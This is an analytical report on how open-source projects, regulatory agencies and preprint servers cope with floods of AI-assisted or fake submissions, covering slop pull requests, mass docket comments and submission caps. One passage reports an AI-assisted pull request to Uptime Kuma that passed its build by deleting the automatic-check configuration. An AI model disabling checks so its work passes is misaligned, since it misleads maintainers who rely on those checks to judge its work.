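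Of these pull requests, 1,748 (97.9%) were closed without being merged, 11 were merged, and 27 were still open. Maintainers closed nine in ten of the rejected ones, and bots or the senders closed the rest. Half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six hours of being opened. Most of that time may have been waiting, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading. It is also not unusually fast, since a study from before AI coding tools found that projects typically dealt with pull requests in less than a day.

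In that older study, projects merged about 85% of pull requests. The contrast with 11 out of 1,786 is less informative than it looks, because maintainers mostly apply a label like "slop" to work they have already decided to reject. The count of 76 repositories is also a minimum, because it leaves out projects that use other words or close such pull requests without labelling them.

The median pull request in the sample changed two files and 37 lines, although a few enormous ones raised the average to almost 1,800 lines. Most of the 1,074 senders sent only one. A size limit or a ban on repeat offenders would therefore have missed most of these pull requests.

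Raskin and colleagues also used the comments on each pull request to record why maintainers had flagged or closed it. The table groups the most common reasons by the step of triage at which a project could apply them. A pull request could have several reasons.

| Step or basis | Reasons maintainers gave | Times given |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Broke contribution guidelines (88), too little evidence of testing (67), failed to build (42) | 197 |
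| Duplicate check | Duplicate of an open pull request (76), already fixed (18), replaced by another (12) | 106 |
| Quick human look | Changes made no sense (122), pointless (92), speculative (46), too large or too small (37) | 297 |
| Closer reading | Did not fix the problem (64), inconsistent (49), poor quality (36) | 149 |
| AI policy | Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| The sender | Account or profile (82), stopped responding (20) | 102 |
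| Suspected AI use | "Looks AI to me" | 117 |
| None | No reason stated | 439 |

Maintainers gave about 1,160 reasons, and a simple automatic check could have caught only about one in six. Most of the others depended on knowing the project. Bots closed 5.9% of the pull requests, so people did nearly all of this triage by hand. Automatic checks may do more than this suggests, because the sample excludes pull requests that failed a check and were closed without a slop label.

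According to the paper's text, most of the pull requests were closed without a reason, but its table puts the number at 439 of 1,779, or about a quarter. (Seven had disappeared before the researchers could examine them.) The true number may be higher, because the listed reasons, including those from bots, add up to only 1,321, and some pull requests had more than one. Two projects, Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python library for command-line programs), contributed 42% of the sample. Without them, the number closed with no reason drops from 439 to 100. Raskin and colleagues suspect that maintainers who have closed many such submissions are too tired to explain each one, though a project may also have decided not to engage, or may have discussed the matter in private.

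Maintainers gave "looked AI-written" as a reason in 117 pull request cases, and bots did so in another 54. This explanation is unhelpful to senders because it identifies no fault in the code. People who wrote the change by hand have nothing to correct, while careful AI users learn only to hide their use of AI better.

### The good work nobody counted

The study cannot show how many of these pull requests the projects should have accepted, because it takes each maintainer's label as given. The manual check that removed 173 items established whether the label referred to AI slop, but not whether the maintainer was right, and nobody reviewed the code afresh. The researchers acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's work for AI output.

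One partial reassurance is that the sender protested in only 4.1% of cases, about 73 pull requests. If many people had lost good work unfairly, more of them might have complained. But protesting takes effort and means arguing in public with someone who has just called your work slop. A newcomer with a single small fix has little reason to bother, particularly when the maintainer gave no explanation to argue with. In earlier research on people whose pull requests had been rejected, about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. Some of the senders who didn't protest may have felt the same way. The 4.1% is also not a reliable minimum for the number of mistakes, because it includes senders who simply lashed out at the maintainers.

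A project could measure its error rate with fairly little effort. It could take a random sample of, say, 100 closed pull requests, remove the label and the sender's name, and give them to a maintainer who had not seen them. If that person wanted ten of them, the project would know that roughly one in ten closures had lost a useful submission. The sample would have to include pull requests that a bot had closed, because otherwise nobody would ever look at them.

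### What reviewers want to see

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting a submission only partly show what would have persuaded them to keep reading it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests they believed AI had largely written. More than three-quarters of the respondents had reviewed at least ten.

Few respondents rejected automated code submissions outright. Two-thirds wanted the code to pass the automatic tests before they began a review, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. They were most likely to postpone a pull request if its description was vague or generic (65%), if it was very large and not divided into parts (51%), or if it changed the software's behaviour without adding tests (51%). A third would postpone one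 whose sender had ignored earlier comments.

When asked about refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, 52% of survey respondents said they would probably accept a person's change without further explanation if it passed the tests. For an AI-written change, the figure was 20%. The survey may exaggerate this gap because the AI question always came second and put more emphasis on the need for human explanation.

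For newcomers, behaviour during the review counted for much more than reputation. 82% of respondents rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential and 81% said the same of evidence of testing, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. This is encouraging for people without a record, but overloaded maintainers do not always judge submissions this way. Lamb puts established accounts ahead of new ones, and Raskin and colleagues found 82 cases in which maintainers cited the sender's profile.

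Individual preferences and project policies also differ on closing pull requests. Only 13% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output, while 56% would first ask the sender to show that they understood it. Yet Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 281 AI policies that found aggressive closure was the most common countermeasure. They suggest that individuals prefer to leave newcomers a way to contribute while overloaded projects make closure a rule, and that some respondents may have given the answer that sounded fairer. Asking every suspected sender for an explanation also takes time that a project with 500 open pull requests may not have.

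### Can AI supply the same signs?

Rahman and colleagues hope that projects can make human judgment visible before reviewers spend time on a submission. The four signs they would require would work as a filter only if AI could not supply them as easily as people can, and there is evidence that AI can supply each one.

Limited scope is the easiest to achieve, since anyone can tell an agent to keep a change small, and the median pull request in the slop sample was only 37 lines. A rationale is only slightly harder, since AI agents can follow installable instructions such as tldraw's *write-pr*, a guide to writing pull request titles and descriptions to the company's standard. Two-thirds of the pull requests labelled as slop also linked to an issue, so they at least appeared to address a known problem.

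Coding agents can write tests, run them and paste in the results. Tests that an agent wrote for its own change may confirm only what it already assumed. In one case that Raskin and colleagues cite, a pull request to the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma made the build pass by removing the configuration of the automatic checks. Rahman and colleagues recommend that coding agents produce validation logs, summaries of how the code came about and declarations of ownership alongside the code. These documents would help reviewers, but they would no longer be proof that a person had done the checking.

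Responding to feedback no longer seems to separate people from machines, although it looks like the hardest sign to automate and Rahman and colleagues argue that it is difficult to do well without understanding the change. Lamb's review comments often receive what appear to be unedited AI replies within minutes. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes contributors who paste the maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever it produces. DataFusion now closes pull requests more readily when the replies are clearly unedited agent output, but maintainers may not recognise a reply if the contributor rewrote it or told the model to be brief.

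A long record on GitHub is not a reliable sign of commitment either. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, points out that someone can build a profile that looks committed without using any of the software, by asking a model to find interesting projects, look for problems in them and send fixes.

So projects cannot rely on these signs to show that a person did the work. Some of the requirements are still worth having because they make a submission quicker to judge, whether a person or a model prepared it. A maintainer can run a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and can read 191 lines faster than 1,200. But a statement that "I have reviewed this code and understand it" saves no checking if a model may have written the statement. Projects would do better to ask for evidence they can verify quickly. This also suits the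 improving quality of AI work. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of his pull requests now involve AI, and he finds that their fixes have gone from completely wrong to roughly right within a year.

These demands place some burden on honest contributors. An agent can produce logs, screenshots and a tidy rationale in moments, whereas someone who writes a small fix by hand must spend extra time on them. A long list of required evidence could therefore favour the contributors who automate most. Baltes and colleagues propose asking for more only when a change is risky, which would limit this burden.

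LangChain's rule lets maintainers control how much code comes in for review, whether or not contributors can prove human effort. An agent can write a persuasive request to work on an issue, but a maintainer decides which issues to approve. Automated requests may then flood the issue tracker instead. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, quotes Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, on what happens when his team marks an issue as suitable for beginners. Ambitious young engineers used to pick up these tasks, and some became regular contributors, but now low-quality AI submissions arrive in less than 24 hours. If the people sending these submissions had to ask for the task first, the team would have less code to review but would still have to choose one person from many plausible requests.

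## Mass comments in regulatory dockets

Unlike the open-source project tldraw, which turns away all outside code, US federal agencies cannot simply refuse public comments on proposed rules. With some exceptions, the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to publish the proposal, let the public comment and consider the comments. Agencies have therefore focused on reading large volumes of comments faster, mainly by grouping those that repeat one another.

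### What an agency owes a commenter

The procedure lawyers call notice and comment begins when an agency publishes a notice describing a problem and proposing a rule to deal with it. Interested people can then send "data, views, or arguments" to the docket, often through the shared website Regulations.gov. The agency must issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedures and recommends improvements, describes agencies' duty to commenters in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). An agency must consider the relevant material it receives. If someone challenges its rule in court, the agency must also show that it answered every comment that raised a significant issue. A court can reject the rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored a well-supported objection.

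An agency's duty to address a comment depends on what the comment raises, so one comment can matter more than a million others. If an engineer shows that the agency priced a part wrongly, the agency has to address the point even if nobody else mentions it. When 100,000 people send the same letter, the agency has to address the letter's points only once, so grouping near-identical comments loses little in law. Texifter, a comment-analysis company, quotes an earlier ACUS recommendation that the law requires agencies to consider all comments, but that a person need not read each of many near-identical ones.

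Most dockets never need protection from mass comments. Corcoran (2023) notes that the average number of comments on a rule remains much closer to its level before online commenting than to the highest totals. But the Environmental Protection Agency received over 4 million comments on its 2014 plan to limit power-plant emissions.

A public body can also restrict how people make submissions without refusing to hear them. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who decides appeals when authorities withhold environmental information, stopped taking appeals by email in April 2026, so people must now use a web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages in which one official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form. A colleague replied that the form would at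 least make it quicker to find the actual submission in a very long appeal. Others worried about accessibility and people who were not "tech savvy".

### Grouping and sampling

Grouping software compares the wording of comments. A common method splits each one into overlapping runs of, say, three words and measures how many runs two comments share:

similarity = runs found in both comments ÷ distinct runs found in either.

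The sentence "The proposed fee would raise the cost of a new water heater for my family" has 15 words and therefore 13 three-word runs. If another person changes "family" to "parents", the two versions share 12 of 14 distinct runs, a similarity of 86%. The software groups comments whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Staff read a representative copy from each group, then the passages that individual senders added or changed.

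Suppose 20,000 people send the same letter and 400 of them add a paragraph of their own. Reading every letter for two minutes would take 667 hours. Reading the shared letter once, for ten minutes, and each addition for two minutes would take 13.5 hours. The additions are worth reading because they may contain facts that the campaign's organisers did not know, such as how the rule would affect a particular building.

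Sampling saves even more time, but it can miss such facts. If staff read 200 letters chosen at random from the 20,000, they will almost certainly see an argument that appears in one letter in 20. But if only 20 of the 20,000 letters contain a piece of evidence, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is about 18%. A random sample can therefore show what a campaign commonly argues, but it is likely to miss a rare comment that the agency would have to answer.

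AI weakens the first step of grouping because a campaign can now give every supporter a differently worded letter. "My household can't afford to pay extra when our old boiler needs replacing" makes much the same complaint as the sentence about the water heater, but the two share no three-word sequence, so their similarity is zero. If a model rewrote all 20,000 letters this thoroughly, software that matched wording would find no groups, and staff would again need 667 hours to read them all.

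Newer software can compare comments by meaning, and it would probably group two sentences that make the same complaint in different words. This helps the agency meet its duty to respond, because one answer can cover both. Similar meaning does not show that the same organisation arranged the comments, since people facing the same cost tend to make the same complaint. An agency can safely group comments by argument, but it needs other evidence, such as a shared sending address, before it labels them a campaign.

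### 22 million comments on net neutrality

The largest known flood of comments came before modern chatbots. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The docket received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that New York's investigators found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

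Both sides of the net neutrality debate had fake support. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. These firms copied names and addresses they already held and falsely reported that the people had agreed to take part. One firm used details from a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not identify who had sent another 1.6 million. These three sets of comments account for nearly all the fakes.

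*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) describes signs an agency might have used to spot the automation. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. About a third of the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains. Only about 6% were unique, so grouping exact copies would have removed most of the volume. But 6% of 22 million is still about 1.3 million texts, which would take one person around 11 working years to read at one minute each.

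Randolph May, a lawyer who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding over 15 years, wrote in a statement published with the ACUS recommendations that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system. Searching for comments with relevant evidence became nearly impossible. Even when a docket accepts every comment, a flood can keep people from finding the useful ones, including outside groups that want to rebut them and judges who later review the rule.

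In May 2021, more than three years after the repeal, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. Investigators did not find that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more firms settled for a total of $615,000. One of them had also fabricated more than half a million responses for other advocacy campaigns between 2017 and 2019. Fines may deter firms that want to stay in business, but these came too late to help the FCC staff managing the docket.

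### The 2021 recommendations

In June 2021, ACUS adopted non-binding advice on floods of comments, which treats three problems separately. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as copies of a letter from an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments have content that software produced. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of somebody who did not send them. One submission can fit all three descriptions, but a form letter that a real person chose to sign fits only the first.

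For mass comments, ACUS recommends that the government give agencies a shared tool for finding duplicates. Agencies can invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures, and can post one example of a repeated letter or only the parts that differ between copies. They should still count the copies in any total they publish and consider giving the public access to all of them. People also need a way to check that their own comment arrived.

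Where feasible, agencies should flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and record in the docket that they have done so. They should also test whether a human is submitting each comment, and disclose when a final rule relies on a comment they know a computer generated. Anyone falsely named as the author of a comment should be able to have it removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline.

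ACUS deliberately left open whether an agency should give any weight to the number of comments on each side, and three of its senior fellows filed statements on that question. Richard Pierce argued that all three problems come from the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite. He considered comments that merely state support or opposition worthless to the agency, because the people who write in are not representative of the public. He predicted that companies with a lot of money at stake would copy the net neutrality campaigns until the noise hid the evidence. May largely agreed and wanted ACUS to consider how to curb computer-generated form comments.

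Nina Mendelson accepted that rulemaking is not a referendum but objected to dismissing ordinary people's views as irrelevant. The Administrative Procedure Act invites "views" as well as data, and many rules involve value judgments. One of her examples is how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to a wheelchair user's dignity. Another is a Coast Guard plan to create zones for live-fire weapons practice in the Great Lakes. The agency considered the plan justified and low-risk, then abandoned it. Mendelson argued that the agency would have detected substantial public resistance if it had seriously sought comments. She suggested that agencies treat a large volume of comments as a reason to investigate further, for example by asking the affected communities what worries them.

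Mendelson's position seems stronger for rules that depend on values. It also implies a limit to grouping identical letters. Staff can learn the argument from one copy, but who signed the letter may affect how much weight the argument deserves, particularly when the signers live beside the pipeline in question. By contrast, a question such as whether a species is endangered depends on its habitat and numbers, and Mendelson agrees that public affection for the animal is not directly relevant.

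Some advocacy groups feared that agencies would use fraud as an excuse to discount real campaigns. Free Press, which supported net neutrality, welcomed ACUS's attempt to distinguish real comments from fake ones but still worried that the advice would portray mass participation as a disruption. Balla and colleagues, whose report to ACUS informed the recommendations, saw the three kinds of comments as a problem to manage, not a crisis. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, so their judgment does not cover campaigns that can vary every letter at almost no cost.

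### H.R. 9643

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), H.R. 9643, would turn parts of this advice into law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsors the bill. As introduced, it would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments in the public docket.

The same version would let an agency post one representative sample of a mass comment instead of every copy. If the comments were variations on a standard text, the agency could post just one of them. Either way, it would have to state how many identical or substantively identical submissions it had received. Under another clause, nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider mass comments, so posting a sample would change what the public can see but not the agency's duty to respond.

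Posting only one version of a letter that senders have personalized is riskier than posting one of many exact copies. If 400 people added their own experience to a standard letter, the public might see none of those additions, and outside experts could not then check them or use them in a legal challenge. ACUS's suggestion to post only the text that differs is safer. The label showing the number of submissions also has a drawback, because it gives a campaign an official total to advertise even if nobody has checked that the senders are real.

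The bill may no longer include the power to post a single sample. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), for the committee's meeting on 22 July 2026. It keeps the verification and the labels but omits that power. The committee approved an amended bill that day, and its summary in *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) does not mention samples. Higgins said that he had changed the language to address Democrats' concerns, but Legis1 records 24 Republican votes in favour and 19 Democratic votes against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists this vote as the bill's latest action, so the bill is still far from becoming law.

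Both texts would give the White House's budget office 240 days to issue guidance and each agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. They define a comment as computer-generated if software primarily produced its substance. An agency could have trouble applying this definition when, for example, someone tells a model about her broken furnace and asks for a letter. She supplied the facts, but the model wrote the prose and perhaps came up with the argument. Checking that a human submitted the comment would not show who produced its substance or whether the name on it was real.

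### 20,000 emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, was a harder test of the idea that comments are not votes. It is a regional body with a board of elected and appointed members, so the federal Act does not govern it. In June 2025 the board considered two rules to encourage a shift from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid fees on gas appliances and faced rising sales targets for electric heating. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

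A California board received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed rules to phase out gas appliances. Items on its agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the proposal 7-5. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board then voted 7-4 to consider weaker options.

The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that describes itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. GovTech republished the newspaper's report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink told the newspaper that the campaign had educated residents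 about costs and made it easy for them to contact the board.

The district's cybersecurity team tried to find out whether the named senders had written the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three had no knowledge of one. Staff also found several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written.

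Three denials show that something went wrong, but they are too few to estimate closely how often it did. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the senders could have been unaware of their letters. They were not a random sample. People who had never written might be more likely to reply, out of anger, or less likely, because they deleted the inquiry as spam. To estimate the share within ten percentage points, the district would need about 100 replies. At the response rate it got, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and the bias in who answers would remain. The district said that it could draw no definitive conclusion.

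The role of AI is also uncertain, despite the headline on the republished report. The Times wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he doubted the denial. Nobody has published evidence that establishes whether or how the campaign used AI. If the campaign used people's names without their consent, the deception would be just as serious if a person had written the letters.

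It is harder still to establish that the emails defeated the rules. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said they made a "massive difference", but he had an interest in saying so, since the article that quoted him advertised the campaign. The board also faced other pressure to reject the rules. About 250 people joined its meeting to argue for or against them, and many opponents spoke about the cost of upgrading their homes. Klink counted almost 40 local governments on his side, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. With a margin of two votes, the emails or any of these other pressures could have mattered.

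Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against another rule on gas water heaters, this one in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, had paid the company. Air district staff noted the apparent local opposition and recommended a one-year delay. Ten people named as senders said they had never written. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the apparent senders knew nothing about the messages. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several communities received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

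California legislators and local officials asked the state's attorney general to investigate the South Coast emails, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The district has considered a more aggressive check of the emails and a secure portal for future comments. Grouping the emails by argument would not have been enough to protect the board, because staff could have reduced all 20,000 to a few arguments in an afternoon and board members would still have known how many there were.

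### Whether numbers move agencies

These cases don't settle whether agencies change rules because many people write. May thought the spending on net neutrality showed that both sides expected the number of comments to matter. The spending is good evidence of what campaigners believed, but they may have been wrong. They may also have wanted something other than to change the FCC's mind. A large number of comments can help an official defend a decision he already wants to make, and internal documents from the industry campaign described its purpose as giving the chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

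In 2020, Balla and colleagues interviewed staff at the FCC, the Environmental Protection Agency and three other federal bodies. The staff knew of no evidence that mass, automated or falsely attributed comments had widely harmed the content of rules. The interviews were not a representative sample, and officials have reason to play down any effect of numbers, since the law expects them to decide on the evidence. Mendelson cites studies of rulemaking that consistently find companies and trade groups have disproportionate influence through comments. If that is right, ordinary people who send form letters are unlikely to be dominating federal rules. The Center for Progressive Reform published an argument that agencies should take the public preferences expressed in such letters more seriously.

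The effect of mass comment campaigns is hard to measure because they form around controversial rules. An agency may weaken a rule after a million letters because of a lawsuit, a new president or the same public anger that produced the letters. A fairer test would compare, within each rulemaking, how often the agency grants requests from campaigns and how often it grants similarly ambitious requests from detailed individual comments. Even then, the organisation behind a campaign usually files a detailed comment asking for the same thing, so a researcher could not easily tell which had influenced the agency.

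Mass comments probably have more influence on local bodies than on federal agencies. A federal agency has to justify its rule in writing to a court, and the fact that most letters opposed a proposal would be a poor justification. A local board decides by vote, some of its members face elections, and it may normally hear from only a handful of people. In the Bay Area, 85 letters were enough to look like a local movement. A batch of comments too small for the FCC to notice could therefore mislead a county commission, which is also less likely to have a cybersecurity team.

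### Better comments from ordinary people

AI could also help the public say more than a form letter does. Proposed rules are long and technical, and companies hire lawyers to respond to them. A bakery owner could ask a model to find the parts of a proposal that affect her ovens, explain what the agency has assumed about costs and help her set out her own figures. The agency would receive evidence it lacked from someone who would otherwise have signed a petition or stayed silent. Mendelson argues that because agencies attribute a lawyer's draft to the client, they should also attribute a form letter written by an advocacy group to the people who submit it. The same reasoning applies to help from a model, provided that the person has read the result and agrees with it.

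A model does not produce this sort of comment automatically. In *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?*, an analyst at the GW Regulatory Studies Center who had read hundreds of public comments found that ChatGPT's attempts were short and often pointed in tone, like those from mass campaigns. Later models can write far longer comments, but without facts from the sender they can offer only general arguments or invented experience. The Irish commissioner's office received AI-written material that was inaccurate or irrelevant, and the material's length made the real complaint harder to find.

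Good AI-written comments would be harder for an agency to handle than form letters. If 500 people each used AI to raise a different, well-supported objection, grouping the comments would save almost no work, and the agency would have to answer every significant point or risk losing the rule in court. An organisation that wanted to delay a rule could deliberately generate hundreds of technical objections that each take an expert half a day to check. Storing AI-written comments separately would not remove the duty to answer their sound points, and it might lead busy staff to overlook a bakery owner's AI-written comment.

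ACUS makes a modest recommendation that would help with both, which is for agencies to state in the notice which questions they need answered and what information would be useful, while remaining open to anything else. In a notice on gas heaters, for example, an agency could ask for the age of the appliance, the type of building and a written quote from an installer. Staff could then compare quotes across hundreds of homes, regardless of how the covering letters were written. People without such details could still object to the rule in a sentence.

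## Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit caps how much one account or person may submit in a given period. It would have done little in Southern California, where more than 20,000 emails appeared to come from different people. A federal agency could hardly use one either, because it would still have to answer any significant point raised in a comment that exceeded the limit. Preprint servers, journals, conferences and funders have weaker obligations to submitters, and several have introduced or tightened limits since 2025.

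### Ways to set a limit

Most caps apply to a period. A cap of two per calendar month is easy to understand, but someone can send two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November. A rolling cap prevents this by counting the papers a person sent in the month or year before each new one.

A forum can also cap how many items one person has open at once. How tight this rule is depends on how quickly the forum works:

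most items one person can send in a month = items allowed open × 30 ÷ days each item stays open.

If a preprint server lets each person have three papers in the queue at a time and clears each paper in two days, one person can still submit 45 a month. If clearing a paper takes ten days, the same rule allows nine. The limit usefully reduces intake when readers fall behind, but honest authors can also submit less because of delays they did not cause.

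Conferences usually set a cap per event, since everyone submits by the same deadline and the organisers must find all the reviewers at once.

Other limits restrict who may post, often for a short time. GitHub lets a project block comments, issues and pull requests from certain accounts for between a day and six months. The block can cover only very new accounts, everyone who has not contributed to the project before, or everyone except approved collaborators. GitHub's newer collaborators-only setting for pull requests has no end date. A project can also close to submissions completely, as curl did for a month. Temporary blocks suit a sudden burst of submissions, because the project can reopen once the burst has passed. Against a steady flood they only postpone the work, unless the project keeps renewing them, which also keeps newcomers out.

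### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv used to leave most rate limiting to its volunteer moderators. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there was an obvious practical limit to how fast one person could write papers, and moderators stepped in when somebody went well beyond it. AI has made that limit much harder to place. On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore gave every submitter the same allowance of two new submissions per calendar month, across all subjects. It calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. An older rule, that nobody may have more than three active submissions at a time, remains in force. It dates from 2024, according to 闻 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

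arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The papers of September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of moderators at about 300. If they shared the work evenly, each would have had about 135 papers that month, or six every weekday, on top of a normal job.

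According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv also complains of "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. A cap suits both problems because both involve one person submitting many papers.

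arXiv counts a paper toward the submitter's cap but not the co-authors'. A rejected paper counts, because moderators have already spent time on it, but a paper doesn't count if its author withdraws it before arXiv announces it. New versions of an existing paper don't count as new submissions, although after the fifth version an author may post only one a week.

### The October total

In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500. So in its first month the cap did not reduce total submissions or hold their growth below the recent trend. A rush to beat the cap cannot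 have inflated the September figure, because arXiv announced the rule on the day it took effect.

One month of data is not enough to tell how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap. Submissions vary with the academic calendar, and arXiv might otherwise have received 45,000 in October. The cap also limits each person's submissions but not the total. If 40,000 people each submitted their full allowance of two papers, arXiv would receive 80,000 in a month.

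Different changes in behaviour could have produced the same total. Heavy submitters may have passed their extra papers to co-authors, leaving the moderators with as much work as before. Or they may have held back their weakest papers while new people submitted better ones, leaving the moderators with more papers to read but fewer to reject. To tell which happened, arXiv would need to compare three figures from the months before and after the change: how many papers came from people who submitted three or more, what share the moderators rejected, and how long papers waited.

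### Heavy senders and light ones

A cap works when the poor submissions come from a few people. In the group with 40 reading hours a week, 60 genuine submissions and 200 poor ones, suppose five people send all the poor ones, 40 apiece. A cap of two items per person per week would leave only ten poor items. Rejecting them would take 100 minutes, so the group could read all 60 genuine submissions, compared with 13 before. If one honest contributor had sent six of the 60, the cap would block four of them, and the group would still read 56.

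Now suppose that 200 people send one poor item each. The cap removes none of them, so the group still has time for only 13 genuine submissions. The honest contributor loses four chances to be among the 13 and nobody gains any reading time. In general,

items a cap removes = the total, over all senders, of what each one sends above the cap.

The 1,786 pull requests labelled as slop look much more like the second case, because most of the 1,074 senders sent only one. Even a lifetime limit of one such pull request per sender would have let 1,074 through and stopped at most 712, or 40%.

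A monthly limit would have stopped fewer of these pull requests, since people could spread several over several months. A lifetime limit set by each project would also have stopped fewer, because a person could have sent one to each of the 76 repositories. No project would want a lifetime limit of one, because it would turn away the second contribution from every potential regular. GitHub's block on people who have not contributed before would probably have stopped many more than any cap, but it would also have stopped every honest newcomer.

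These figures assume that each person has one account. Under a cap of two items a week, a heavy sender would need 20 accounts to keep sending 40. If a new account took two minutes to open, the 19 extra ones would take 38 minutes, and the cap would then no longer limit that sender. A cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open extra accounts.

### Caps at journals, conferences and funders

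The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) is stricter than arXiv's rule. Since 4 November 2026, nobody may be an author on more than three submissions in any twelve months, though an author can request a waiver for a fourth once per calendar year. Submissions had risen by 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. The journal bans multiple profiles and requires each team to declare that all its members are within the limit. Someone using an invented name could make a false declaration without the risk an established scholar would face.

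The editors argue that the cap is very unlikely to keep out anything worth publishing, because they know of nobody in recent years who has published more than three articles there in twelve months. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose an author has six equally good papers, each with a one-in-ten chance of acceptance. On average, she would publish 0.6 papers if she sent all six and 0.3 if she sent three. The cap halves her expected output even though she was never likely to publish more than three. She loses less if her papers differ in quality and she can tell which are best.

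Another journal, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART), has linked its cap to the quality of an author's submissions. The *Journal Policy Update* (2026) from the Public Management Research Association, to which JPART belongs, describes a one-year pilot that began in July. From 2027, an author may submit three manuscripts per calendar year, but may not submit another that year once two have been rejected without review. For the rest of 2026, the limits are four submissions and three such rejections, counting papers sent since January. arXiv counts rejected and accepted papers equally toward its limit, whereas JPART's rule further restricts authors who send unsuitable work. Editors have to make those rejections anyway, so collecting this information takes them no extra time.

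AI conferences capped submissions well before the current flood. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) lists limits for 2025 that range from seven papers per author at KDD, a data-mining conference, to 25 at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. IJCAI, a general AI conference, allowed ten in 2018, six in 2020 and eight from 2021. Funders have since adopted caps too. Shah (2026) notes in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allows each researcher six grant applications a year. That limit dates from 2025.

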